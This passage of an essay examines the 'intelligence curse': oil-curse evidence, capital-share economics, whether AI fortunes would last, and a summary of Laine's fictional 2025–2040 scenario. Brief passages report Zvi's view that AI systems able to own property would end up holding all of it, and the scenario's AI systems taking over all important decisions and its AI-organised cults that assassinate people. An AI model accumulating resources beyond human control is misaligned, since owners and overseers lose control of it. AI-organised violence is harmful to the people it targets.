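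Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. Their first objection is that the long period hides a change. No country produced much oil before 1918, and as late as 1949 only four did. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies took most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Then governments renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, that protection should have begun around then.

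From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without major oil production became democratic at about the same rate, a little under 2% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.5% a year for countries without major production and 0.7% for those with it. Compounded over those 22 years, the chance of a democratic transition was roughly 54% for countries without major production and 15% for those with it.

Andersen and Ross also object to comparing a country only with its own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much faster, so oil may still have slowed their democratization.

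The reply is strong, but it doesn't establish what caused the change. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove it was nationalisation, because nobody has reliable data on when each government took control. Soviet power collapsed during the same period, which brought democracy to much of eastern Europe for reasons unrelated to oil, though their models allow for regional waves of democracy. The estimated effect is also fairly small. A large rise in oil income, about 2,600 dollars per person, lowers a country's democracy score by between one and five points out of 100 over five years, depending on the start date used for the change.

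Countries whose oil is running out offer another test. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed 36 producers whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. This is what one would expect if oil money had been holding democracy back, although the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

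### Countries that were democratic first

Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 developing countries with a statistical double, a combination of several other countries that had a similar democracy score before the oil discovery. India's double, for example, was about half Japan and two-fifths Costa Rica. Most of the 12 later scored lower on democracy than their doubles. India and Colombia, the only two that had been firmly democratic to begin with, showed no significant change.

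Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence that established democracies can escape the resource curse, but two countries, India and Colombia, are a small sample. Masi and Ricciuti also measured change from the year when oil discoveries peaked, which can be long after the first discovery. Neither exception depended heavily on resources, so both governments still needed their taxpayers. In the years before the peak, resource rents were about 2% of GDP in India and 7% in Colombia, compared with 48% in Gabon.

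Optimists usually cite Norway. It adopted a constitution in 1814, became independent in 1905 and had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press long before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The state takes most of the oil profit and puts its oil income into a fund that the central bank manages under rules from the finance ministry. The fund invests only abroad, and the government can withdraw money only with parliament's approval. Since 2001, a guideline has limited withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return, which the government now puts at 3% a year.

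The rules for Norway's oil fund work because Norwegian politicians keep to them. A parliamentary majority could drop the spending guideline, so the fund depends on accountability that Norway already had, and a similar fund could not easily create that accountability elsewhere. Venezuela, where oil came before democracy, held competitive elections for about four decades and still ended up under authoritarian rule.

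Norway also never stopped needing its people to work and pay taxes. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue, and the fund holds a little over 300,000 dollars per person. Withdrawing 3% a year pays for roughly 9,000 dollars of public spending per person, which helps a great deal but is nowhere near enough to run the country. Norway therefore shows that a good democracy can manage a windfall, but not what would happen to a democracy whose citizens had almost no taxable work.

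### Where AI differs from oil

The intelligence curse looks more dangerous than the resource curse for several reasons, the most important being that oil rulers still need human soldiers. Eibl and Hertog list defections from the security forces among the risks of repression, and this is partly why a frightened ruler benefits from spending on schools and clinics. With reliable autonomous weapons, a ruler like Sultan Said might never have to worry about a revolt or a palace coup.

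Oil states also need workers. The Gulf monarchies rely heavily on foreign workers, who cannot vote and whom the government can send home, so their rulers have already made the economy less dependent on citizens, which weakens citizens' bargaining power. But foreign workers can still strike or leave, while AI systems that did what their owners wanted would not.

An oil exporter earns its money from countries full of working people and relies on them for machinery, medicine and often military protection. This gives outsiders some influence, as Britain had in Oman. A state with its own AI, factories and power supply could be much more self-sufficient, though no country is close to that yet, since even the leading AI countries depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. If every powerful state came to live on AI income, perhaps no government would have much interest in how the others treated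 their people.

Oil also runs out, and evidence from the 36 declining producers suggests that people regain some influence when it does. If AI income kept growing, nothing similar would force a government to rely on its citizens again. Rulers who expect their oil to run out also have a reason to educate people for the economy that follows, and AI would remove that reason too.

Private ownership, however, is a reason to expect a weaker curse, at least for governments. Andersen and Ross found no clear curse in the decades when companies kept most of the oil rent, and private companies own most AI capital today. Their profits are also easier to move than an oil field. *Position* notes that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by transferring intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that struggled to tax AI would have to keep taxing something else, so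 it would keep some interest in its people's earnings as long as they still earned income.

But this makes governments less like rentiers without making the owners more accountable. The oil companies of the 1950s didn't answer to the people of the countries where they drilled, and governments eventually overcame them by seizing wells that couldn't be moved. Data centres can't be moved easily either, but a company can quickly copy a model to another country. Taxing AI heavily enough to support everyone would also recreate the conditions that Andersen and Ross blame for the oil curse, in which a government depends on a few lucrative sources of income. Norway's experience suggests that such dependence is safer when strong institutions come first.

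Competition between AI companies could weaken the curse further. Oil is so profitable partly because it is scarce and exporters have colluded to raise its price. If several companies sell equally good AI, they may push the price down until most of the benefit goes to their customers, leaving those companies little rent. The owners of scarce chips, land and electricity might collect the rent instead, so the result depends on which parts of the AI economy stay hard to copy.

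The most hopeful difference is that some leading AI companies are in old democracies, since oil seems to do its political damage mainly in countries that are already authoritarian. This is less reassuring about China, the other main home of leading AI companies. Even for democracies, the evidence is limited, because the democracy scores in these studies mostly measure things like fair elections, voting rights and free speech. The country in the fifteen-year sketch of gradual entrenchment could keep a high score throughout.

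## Whether early owners of AI capital would keep their lead

The early owners of AI capital would keep their lead only if most income went to capital and the same people went on owning it. A fortune in AI companies is less secure than an oil field, which stays with whoever controls the land, because a better rival can take the companies' customers and heirs can spend the money. If such fortunes kept changing hands, no small group would stay in control for long. Economists have a standard formula for how income divides between capital and labour, but they know much less about which families would end up with the capital.

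### How more capital changes who earns what

The formula is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. It gives an economy's output from the capital and labour that go into it:

$$Y = A\left[\alpha K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. The capital weight $\alpha$ (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much capital matters in production. The elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ (sigma) measures how easily capital can replace labour. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined and economists use a simpler one, $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$.

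If owners and workers each earn what their last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is

$$s_K = \frac{\alpha k^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}}{\alpha k^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)}$$

where $k$ is capital per worker, measured so that it starts at 1. With a capital weight of 0.4, capital starts with 40% of income. Suppose capital per worker then grows a hundredfold while technology stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, the term with $k$ becomes the square root of 100, which is 10. Capital's share is then 4 divided by 4.6, or about 87%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same term becomes one hundredth, and capital's share falls below 1%.

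| Elasticity | Output per worker | Capital's share | Total income from capital | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 0.7% | down 97% | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 21 times as high | 87% | 46 times as high | 4.6 times as high |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is low, extra machines are almost useless without extra people to run them. Owners then compete for the same workers, and as a group they lose by building more machines. When the elasticity is high, machines stay useful as their number grows, and their owners take most of the gains.

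Wages rise in every row, though. Owners could receive nearly nine-tenths of an economy's income while workers earned over four times what they used to, so a falling labour share does not by itself mean poverty.

Historically, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour seems to have been below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which they would have had less reason to do if machines could easily replace it.

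### When wages would collapse

In *The economics of transformative AI*, a recorded talk, Korinek expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse suddenly. In a model he and a co-author built to explain why, production consists of many tasks that all have to get done. People can do any of them, but machines can do only the automated ones.

As a simplified example, suppose an economy has 100 workers and 300 robots, each of which does one unit of work a day, and every product needs the same fixed mix of tasks. If robots can do half the tasks, people must do the other half, so the 100 workers limit output to 200 units and 200 robots sit idle. Because there are spare robots, nobody pays to rent one, and the workers collect all the output, 2 units each. Pay keeps rising as robots become able to do more tasks, and reaches almost 4 units each just before they can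 do three-quarters of them.

Past that point, there are too few robots to do all the tasks they can do, so some workers must do tasks that a robot could do equally well. Employers will pay those workers no more than a robot costs. Since any worker can do any task, nobody else can charge more, and everyone's pay drops to 1 unit. Output has not fallen, but 300 of the 400 units now go to the robots' owners. Pay would fall less abruptly if tasks could partly substitute for one another.

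More robots would delay the collapse. With 900 of them, the threshold would be 90% of tasks, so wages depend on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast machines are built. Wages might rise forever if people never ran out of tasks too complex for machines. After full automation, wages could recover if AI made both people and robots more productive. In the example, a tenfold gain would raise pay from 1 unit to 10. Wages would fall further if production ran short of something in fixed supply, such as land.

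Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, January 2025) makes that shortage central to its long-run forecast. Barnett worries that, in the short run, AI workers could multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they need. If labour's exponent in the simpler formula is 0.6, ten times as many workers, human or artificial, with the same capital would cut wages by 60%. Reversing this would take ten times as much capital or technology about two and a half times as productive. Barnett thinks faster innovation could well keep wages up for many years.

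In the long run, he expects innovation to slow as it nears physical limits, while land and energy stay scarce. That scarcity could take a very long time to hurt anyone. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income. If that share stayed constant, multiplying both labour and capital a thousandfold would lower wages by only 29%. But the share could rise steeply once land ran short, and wages would then fall much faster.

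Barnett also explains why wages might fall below subsistence. In a purely human economy, wages that low would kill workers, and the shortage would push pay back up. If AI can do every job, the lowest sustainable wage is whatever it costs to run the AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He didn't derive these estimates from a model, but he did account for laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer human workers.

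*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) nevertheless predicts that full automation would make most people much better off, because wages are only one source of income. Investment income, for example, would help people who had investments.

### Why Trammell and Patel expect a permanent owning class

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or another shock interrupts this. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When rich people accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and wages went up, as in the first row of the table. But they think AI and robots will move the economy to the last row, where Piketty will probably be right.

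About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Much of what poorer people own is housing, which contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres. Land might eventually become valuable, but a typical house includes very little land. For the price of the median American house, someone could buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

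From this starting point, they expect the gap to keep widening because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early staff and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. Today, founders who become rich also displace some of the established rich. If AI systems found the companies, those fortunes will go to whoever owns the AI.

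Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to people who were already very rich when AI replaced labour, or to their heirs. Within that group, wealth will go to those who save most and invest for the long run. Poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones, because they have mostly done so by bringing modern equipment to underused workers.

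### Would capital really take everything?

Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. Unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, reaching 100% would require capital to grow without limit relative to labour. Investors will fund that growth only if each new machine earns enough to reward them for waiting, which Albrecht suggests takes about 3% a year, and to cover its loss of value. Rapid progress could make AI hardware lose 30% of its value each year, in which case a new machine would have to earn 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If it earned less, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

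Depreciation may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Old machines lose value quickly when better ones get cheaper, but lower prices also let an owner buy more machines with the same money. AI hardware also doesn't always lose value that quickly. When Patel interviewed Trammell and the economist Alex Imas in June 2026, he noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since.

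Albrecht's objection weakens the claim that owners would get everything, but gradual entrenchment does not require them to. People who owned most of the capital would be enormously rich even if only 75% of income went to capital. The other 25% would matter because the workers who still earned it could strike, save and pay taxes.

Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gives a different reason why labour's share might hold up. If machines make most things abundant, people may spend more on services in which they value having a human involved, such as a doctor who explains a diagnosis. Suppose automated goods become a hundred times as plentiful, but people want so few more of them that the price of each falls by 99.5%. Total spending on them would halve. According to Patel, the economist Chad Jones found a similar pattern in computing, whose share of the economy has been falling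 even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold.

An experiment by Imas gives some idea of how strongly people prefer human work. Participants could pay real money for an art print made by either a person or an AI. When they believed that only one print existed, they valued the human one much more. When they heard that there would be 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same for the AI one. People seem to pay for a connection with the maker, but less so when the work is mass-produced. A nurse or tutor, who deals with one person at a time, might therefore keep an advantage over AI better than a printmaker would.

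In *AI and the Human Condition*, his Stratechery reply to the essay, the technology writer Ben Thompson is more confident that people will want human art, company and conversation. He points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, as workers moved into better-paid kinds of work that nobody had foreseen.

Trammell responds by imagining a Mongolian of the distant past who predicts that once automation makes horses, yogurt and yurts plentiful, people will spend all their money on singers. In fact, people found many new machine-made things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same to happen again but accepts that either outcome is possible. Imas says economists lack the data on consumer preferences needed to settle the question.

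### A large capital share and a lasting fortune

Even if capital earned all income, who received it would depend on who owned the capital. Everyone might own an equal share through a public fund, or a few families might own everything and lose it to others within a generation. The same families would keep pulling ahead only if their fortunes kept growing faster than other people's.

Suppose capital earns 10% a year for twenty years. An owner with 10 million dollars saves 90% of the return, so the fortune grows by 9% a year and reaches about 56 million. A household with 100,000 dollars saves 20% of its return and reaches about 149,000. The owner began 100 times as rich as the household and ends up about 377 times as rich. If they had saved the same proportion of their returns, the ratio would still be 100.

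The gap in this example widens even if nobody is greedy or careless. In the first year, the owner spends 100,000 dollars and the household spends 8,000. If the household could live on a public grant and save its whole return, it would have about 673,000 dollars after twenty years, and the owner would be only 83 times as rich. A 2% yearly wealth tax on the owner would do less, because the fortune would still grow by about 7% a year and the ratio would rise to about 260. Keeping the ratio at 100 would take a yearly tax of about 7%.

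Besides saving, the gap between the return on capital, $r$, and the economy's growth rate, $g$, can affect how concentrated wealth becomes. Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy* describes models in which people's wealth also rises and falls by chance, and a larger gap leaves more of the wealth at the very top. An AI boom could raise both rates, so high returns would not necessarily widen the gap. If total wealth grew by 9% a year, the owner in the example would grow richer relative to the household without gaining a larger share of it.

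### What wears fortunes down

Competition is the most immediate threat to the first AI fortunes. According to Epoch AI's research page *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a customer $1 million now would cost about $77,000 in a year.

Falling prices do not show that developers' profits are falling. If the price drops to a thirteenth and customers buy twenty times as much, revenue rises by about half. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in June 2026. Private American companies generally do not have to publish audited accounts, so profit figures for them are often unaudited claims or leaks.

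It is also unclear who would benefit if AI companies earned little. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who used them to ship goods. Imas contrasts electricity, which mainly benefited its users, with social media, whose platforms kept much of the profit. He thinks AI could be like electricity if models that anyone can download stay only six to nine months behind the best private ones. But the leading company might extend its lead if its models learned from every job they did, or if AI helped to build better AI. And if chips stay scarce, as the rising price of renting an H100 chip suggests, cheap AI could still make chip owners rich.

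Competition between companies does little harm to someone who owns a bit of all of them. Patel suggests that the Rockefellers' descendants are not trillionaires partly because index funds, which buy a small piece of every large public company, did not exist for much of the twentieth century. Most of today's value came from a small fraction of the economy of a hundred years ago, so a family that missed those investments fell behind. Trammell said in the June interview that buying a share of the whole economy was already fairly easy and would probably get easier, despite the recent growth of private firms. Easy access to the whole market weakens the essay's claim that the rich would keep earning higher returns, but it also makes old fortunes safer, because an heir no longer needs to pick the right companies.

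Heirs can still lose everything by taking too much risk. If a bet gives a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, someone who stakes a whole fortune on it every year has less than a 1% chance of having anything left after ten years. Someone who stakes a fifth each time will typically grow richer by about 2% a year. Staking a fifth follows the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to bet to grow as fast as possible over the long run. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone has access to the same investments and saves at the same rate, people who follow something like the rule will eventually own nearly everything. AI advisers could teach it to anyone, but newcomers would have to take bigger risks to catch up, and most would go bankrupt.

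Many great fortunes shrank because their owners spent them. Imas points out that industrialists built libraries and bought things to win admiration, and he expects most rich people to tire of accumulating. Trammell replies that some never do. Even if nine heirs in ten spend freely, the tenth will eventually own most of what is left, so spending may change who belongs to the owning class without eliminating the class. In an economy with no wages, a family that had spent its capital could rarely earn it back.

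AI could also make it harder for heirs to spend their inheritance. A trust with an AI trustee might follow its founder's instructions for centuries, without tiring or giving in to sympathy for the heirs. American foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 30% would still grow by about a quarter. But these arrangements depend on the law. Many Western countries once let families tie up land so that no heir could sell it, and abolished the practice one or two centuries ago.

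Dividing a fortune among heirs narrows the gap between rich and poor families only if the rich have more children, because poorer families divide their savings too. If the owner in the earlier example had three children and the household had one, each of the owner's children would inherit 126 times as much as the household's child. With equal numbers of children, the ratio would stay at 377. If medicine made people live much longer, owners might not hand over their fortunes at all.

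### Whether large inequalities have ever shrunk peacefully

Taxation can reduce a fortune that survives all of this, but governments may not tax heavily enough without a crisis. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large inequalities have almost never shrunk much in peaceful times. In his account, the large reductions came from wars that mobilised whole populations, violent revolutions, state collapse or deadly plagues.

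Labour-replacing AI would weaken most of these levelling forces. The Black Death raised wages because it made workers scarce. In the formula above, killing half the workforce doubles capital per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5, this cuts capital's share of income from 40% to 25%, but with an elasticity of 2, where capital replaces workers more easily, it raises the share to about 49%. Governments taxed the rich heavily during the world wars partly because they were asking millions of ordinary people to fight. A government with an army of drones would not need those soldiers, and could also use the drones to put down revolutions. State collapse could still destroy fortunes, since shares in a company are worth little when no court enforces shareholders' rights.

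Piketty gives politics a larger role than Scheidel does. In Conversations with Tyler's *Thomas Piketty on the Politics of Equality*, an interview about his later work, he traces the growing equality of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to movements against aristocratic and colonial societies. Many of those movements involved revolution or war, so this only partly answers Scheidel. Sweden is a better counterexample because it stayed out of both world wars, yet its incomes became far more equal during the twentieth century. Scheidel responds that the wars put pressure on neutral countries too. Income inequality also fell in peacetime across much of Latin America in the 2000s, although the region remained among the most unequal in the world.

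These cases suggest that wealth can be levelled peacefully, but they are only partly reassuring about AI. Swedish workers won much of what they gained through strong unions that could strike. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in some ways, though, as long as democracy lasted. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to reward hard work, and people tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

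All these forecasts assume that courts keep recognising the owners' claims. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, calls this one of the essay's unstated assumptions, and Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI transforming everything except the property law of 2025. Zvi also doubts that people would keep owning the capital. He expects that AI systems, if they could hold property, would invest better than any human and end up with all of it. Scenarios of gradual entrenchment leave out this danger because they assume that AI systems do what their owners want.

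Even then, Zvi expects a democracy that still controlled its capital to redistribute much of it once inequality became extreme. If democratic control failed, the people with real power would decide which property claims to honour, and early owners could keep their fortunes only if they were among those people or had their protection.

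## A History of the Future, 2025–2040: entrenchment told year by year

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* follows owners, voters and party leaders over fifteen years, so it covers the politics that economic models of capital leave out. It is fiction about real companies and countries, written by Laine as one guess at what would happen if the AI trends of early 2025 continued. He made it specific, down to prices and product names. The AI systems in it nearly always do what their owners want, yet by 2040 most people have lost their influence over the world and even the owners have little influence left.

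### 2025 to 2027: companies stop hiring

In the story, AI transforms programming first, because the work is digital and valuable, and a computer can check whether a program runs. By 2027, a simple app costs a few dollars to make and a very complicated one $100 to $10,000. But programmers mostly keep their jobs, because non-technical managers are afraid of breaking systems they don't understand, and technical managers don't want to be in charge of fewer people. The big technology companies even hire extra staff for a while to supervise the coding systems.

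In 2026, however, companies almost stop hiring new software engineers. Other offices cut back on junior staff too, because their existing employees get more done with AI. These are the early stages of the pyramid replacement that Drago and Laine described two months after the story came out. The people who lose out are young, few and unlikely to vote, so politicians can ignore them.

Governments still have more power than AI companies at this point. The companies need permits, connections to the power grid and exemptions from tariffs, and they want Pentagon contracts, so they usually comply when Washington hints at what it wants. In China, language models censor messages instantly, so the Communist Party finds society easier to control and can pay less attention to consumers and more to its military.

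The intelligence curse first appears in a discussion of birth rates. By late 2026, so many people are talking to AI companions instead of each other that governments worry about falling fertility. South Korea bans personalised companions in 2027, and other countries pay online influencers to praise marriage and children. But the more forward-looking politicians are privately starting to realise that a shrinking population will not harm the national interest once AI runs the economy.

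Nobody changes a law because of this. Most adults still work and pay tax in 2027, so the politicians are reacting to a future they expect. This is one way incentives could take effect early, as Drago and Laine later argued in reply to critics who thought the incentives would act too slowly. The change is also nearly impossible to observe from outside, because a government that had stopped caring about its population might keep funding baby bonuses for years.

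### 2027 to 2030: the "bitter law of business"

The "bitter lesson" of AI research is that methods using more computing power tend to beat those that rely on human cleverness. Laine extends it to business. In the scenario, by late 2027 a dollar buys as much programming as an outstanding engineer could do in a day in 2020, and the AI finishes it in a minute or two. Technical talent alone no longer gives a founder much of an advantage.

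A typical founder is now a company department or a rich person with an AI system that searches the internet for opportunities. The system starts a hundred automated businesses at once, each testing a slightly different idea. Most fail. One survivor might bring in a few tens of thousands of dollars by letting caterers bid to supply lunches to a dozen Brazilian schools. Someone who spends $100,000 on this over a year can fairly reliably do somewhat better than the stock market, though the advantage shrinks over time.

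Returns like that matter because getting them takes spare money and very little skill, so outsiders can no longer rise through business. They would not let anyone dominate a country. The largest fortunes in the story come from owning AI companies. In 2028, OpenAI is still private, and investors value it at about $10 trillion, roughly the same as Microsoft. They value Anthropic and Alphabet at about $3 trillion each. The AI companies' leaders and researchers are all multimillionaires, and what everyone else will do for a living does not feel pressing to them.

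The richest companies don't succeed in every industry. In the scenario, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, secretly launches automated businesses to take over industries that have been slow to adopt AI. These businesses beat some health insurers but often fail because they lack industry-specific knowledge. Altman also worries about competition regulators and his own popularity, so public opinion still limits what an owner can do.

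Office workers turn to politics to protect their jobs. In the United States, Democrats want laws that require a human in many company and government decisions. Critics object that these humans would approve whatever the AI produced and collect a salary. Supporters reply that this is the purpose, since the country can't yet afford a generous basic income and pointless jobs would distribute money with less disruption. The Republicans oppose the plan and win the presidency in 2028, helped by a strong economy. The European Union passes a milder version.

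### The 2030s: sinecures, robot licences and grants

By the early 2030s, many office workers in rich countries do only a few hours of work a day. They check on the AI systems, attend meetings and approve decisions that legally require human approval. Companies could dismiss many of them but are not sure which ones matter. Some that try lose a person whose unwritten knowledge the organisation depended on, and others face online campaigns or even assassinations by AI-organised cults of former employees. So most companies keep their staff, don't replace those who retire, and cancel contracts with foreign suppliers, which have no votes to protect them. These cancellations end export-led growth in services for India and the Philippines.

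Robots arrive more slowly than software. OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029 and reaches a rate of a million a year in late 2031. In 2033, manufacturers worldwide ship 40 million humanoid robots, which do the work of about 80 million people because they need less rest. By 2035, robots do as much work as about a billion people.

Manual workers have watched office workers lose their careers and are better prepared. After a burst of layoffs, the Republicans narrowly win the 2032 election on a promise to spread robot ownership, and pass the PROSPER Act the next year. It bars robot manufacturers from selling most services directly to consumers. Only local licence holders can sell these services, each in a territory of usually 30,000 to 150,000 people, and they can borrow from the government to buy the robots. A man in Prescott, Arizona, might own ten plumbing robots. He does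 almost nothing, because AI handles the planning and accounts, but officially he is a small-business owner and receives no welfare.

The law spreads ownership less widely than promised. Robot plumbers are all much the same, so profits depend on keeping competitors out, and people with money and connections get most of the licences. As a rough calculation, if territories average 70,000 people, a country of 340 million has about 4,900 of them. With twenty kinds of service and three owners for each in every territory, there would be roughly 290,000 licence holders, or fewer than one American in a thousand. In the story, marrying into an owning family becomes a common way to get ahead.

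A national elite of politicians, billionaires and senior advisers sits above these local families. They still feel some duty towards everyone else, though less each year, and spend most of their energy competing with each other for status. They agree that the United States must beat China and should do so by keeping the population calm and letting the robot economy grow as fast as possible.

Europe looks after its people through patronage. By 2036, almost everyone in the European Union lives on some kind of state payment, in return for taking part in elaborate bureaucratic and cultural rituals. The system is too complicated for humans to understand without AI. Interest groups had blocked a simple basic income because each wanted special treatment.

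In 2034, the Chinese Communist Party tells citizens that living standards must stop rising for a while, at about $37,000 per person in 2025 dollars, so that the state can invest more in robots. The Party has also been automating its armed forces so that disloyal soldiers cannot threaten it.

The scenario's worst outcomes are in poor countries and dictatorships. Rulers and their associates get most of the robots, and surveillance and cheap military drones remove the danger of a revolt. North Korea lets much of its population starve and sterilises the rest, sparing about 10,000 senior officials. India, Bangladesh and Brazil close their borders to almost all trade and ban robots and neural networks.

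### What people still decide

In the early 2030s, AI systems are far better than anyone at mathematics and programming but only about as good as people at long projects with unclear goals, so humans still make the real strategic decisions in companies and governments. They delegate more as the systems improve. In 2037, the United States and China fire weapons at each other's unmanned factories on Mars, and AI diplomats settle the dispute by dividing the solar system between the two countries.

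By 2040, AI systems make effectively all important decisions, even where their official role is to advise. Robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people, roughly 500 for every person alive. Owners legally control this economy and are getting richer, but they no longer understand it and have no obvious reason to stop it. Laine thinks people could control each AI and still not control the future, because the activities that bring in the most resources will spread fastest, whatever people ask their systems to do, and will eventually shape the world more than anyone's wishes do.

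One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were fully on their side. An adviser that served its owner could explain what was going on, or warn that a choice would leave the owner powerless in ten years. An owner who followed such advice would still lose out to competitors who did not. But the owners could tell their systems to negotiate a joint limit, much as the two governments do over Mars. "A History of the Future" doesn't explain why they never try this with the robot economy.

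Another reader doubted that competition would be so unforgiving, arguing that keeping one's values might take so small a share of a robot economy's resources that slightly faster-growing rivals would never drive out everyone else. Laine answered that more intelligence should make competition tighter, but he saw plausible arguments for either relentless competition or a permanent lock-in. Only a lock-in would leave a small group in lasting control, so the story's ending is not clearly a case of gradual entrenchment, though its mid-2030s come closer.

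### Where ordinary people lose their leverage

People lose their importance at work years before they lose their political influence. By 2030, many office workers could go on strike without their employers losing much, but they still win laws that protect their salaries. In 2032, the threat to manual jobs decides a presidential election. The most important change comes around 2034 and 2035, when robots can do nearly all manual work and the American military has millions of robot soldiers and hundreds of millions of small drones. After that, a general strike could no longer stop the economy, nor could a mutiny by human troops stop the government.

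In the story, Americans can still vote, and public opinion still has some effect. In 2036, voters are so outraged by atrocities in Venezuela that the president removes its government, which by then takes little more than an order. But voters win no further major concessions for themselves after the PROSPER Act. By about 2040, government spending on people resembles today's foreign aid. Most people approve of it in principle, but there is constant pressure to cut it because it serves no powerful interest group.

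This comparison is hard to accept for a democracy. Foreign aid is easy to cut because its recipients can't vote in the country that pays for it. If most American adults lived on public money, a party that promised to double their grants ought to win. Something would have to stop this majority from raising its grants, such as persuasive AI propaganda, two parties that depended on the same owners, or officials who ignored the result. Laine's story has elements that could lead to each of these, but it doesn't show any of them defeating an electoral majority. Like *The Intelligence Curse*, it leaves open how voters would lose the power to tax.

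In the story, enormous wealth protects people better than their votes do. Governments struggle to spend more than 1% of their resources on people, but by 2040 the world's manufacturing output is over a thousand times its 2025 level, so 1% of it would be over ten times the entire output of 2025. Almost all Americans are reasonably well off, and Laine expects everyone else to be too within a few years, with some luck over who is in power. People in weaker states also benefit when a superpower finds their rulers too cruel, though China tolerates more cruelty from its allies than at home.

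### Would an elite's self-image protect people?

After seeing what happens in North Korea, the Chinese leadership meets to decide how to treat a population it no longer needs. After a power struggle, the Party commits itself to "the perpetual existence of at least one billion Han Chinese people". They will live in families, be free to have children, and enjoy at least the standard of living that $40,000 a year bought in a rich country in 2025. The Party will keep strict control over ideology, culture and strategy forever.

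It is a generous promise in material terms and a clear statement of permanent rule. China has close to 1.3 billion Han people today, so their number could fall by more than a fifth without breaking the promise. It does not protect the country's roughly 125 million people from other ethnic groups, and nobody outside the Party could enforce it. One reader nevertheless thought people should ask for such guarantees now, while they are still easy to get.

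Laine defended the idea that leaders might keep such a promise in reply to a reader. The reader hoped instead that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, would hold important posts at AI companies and look after people who had no power. Laine thought a few well-meaning individuals would matter less than what a country's leaders believed about themselves. In his story, American leaders see themselves as people who love freedom, and Chinese leaders as the guardians of a civilisation that must continue.

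Laine supported this with Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*, a history of the early British campaign against slavery. As he summarized it, many Britons first turned against slavery because it insulted their idea of themselves as an unusually free people, and arguments about the suffering of enslaved people mattered less. He concluded that concern for its own image had largely restrained the elite's treatment of a powerless group.

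British abolition shows that self-image can matter, but also that it can work slowly. Britons had taken pride in their liberty for generations while their ships carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 but only passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Pressure also came from outside the elite. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, and enslaved people in Jamaica launched a major revolt at the end of 1831. In this scenario's late 2030s, petitions might still embarrass a government, but a revolt would probably fail.

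A ruling group can also change what it is proud of. Leaders who valued Chinese civilisation might decide that AI systems could carry it on without a billion people. In Laine's own story, the American elite's sense of duty fades as its members realise that they don't depend on anyone. Self-image might restrain cruelty for a generation or two, which would be valuable, but it would be weak protection against rulers who never had to give up power.

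### Four assumptions that keep the story gradual

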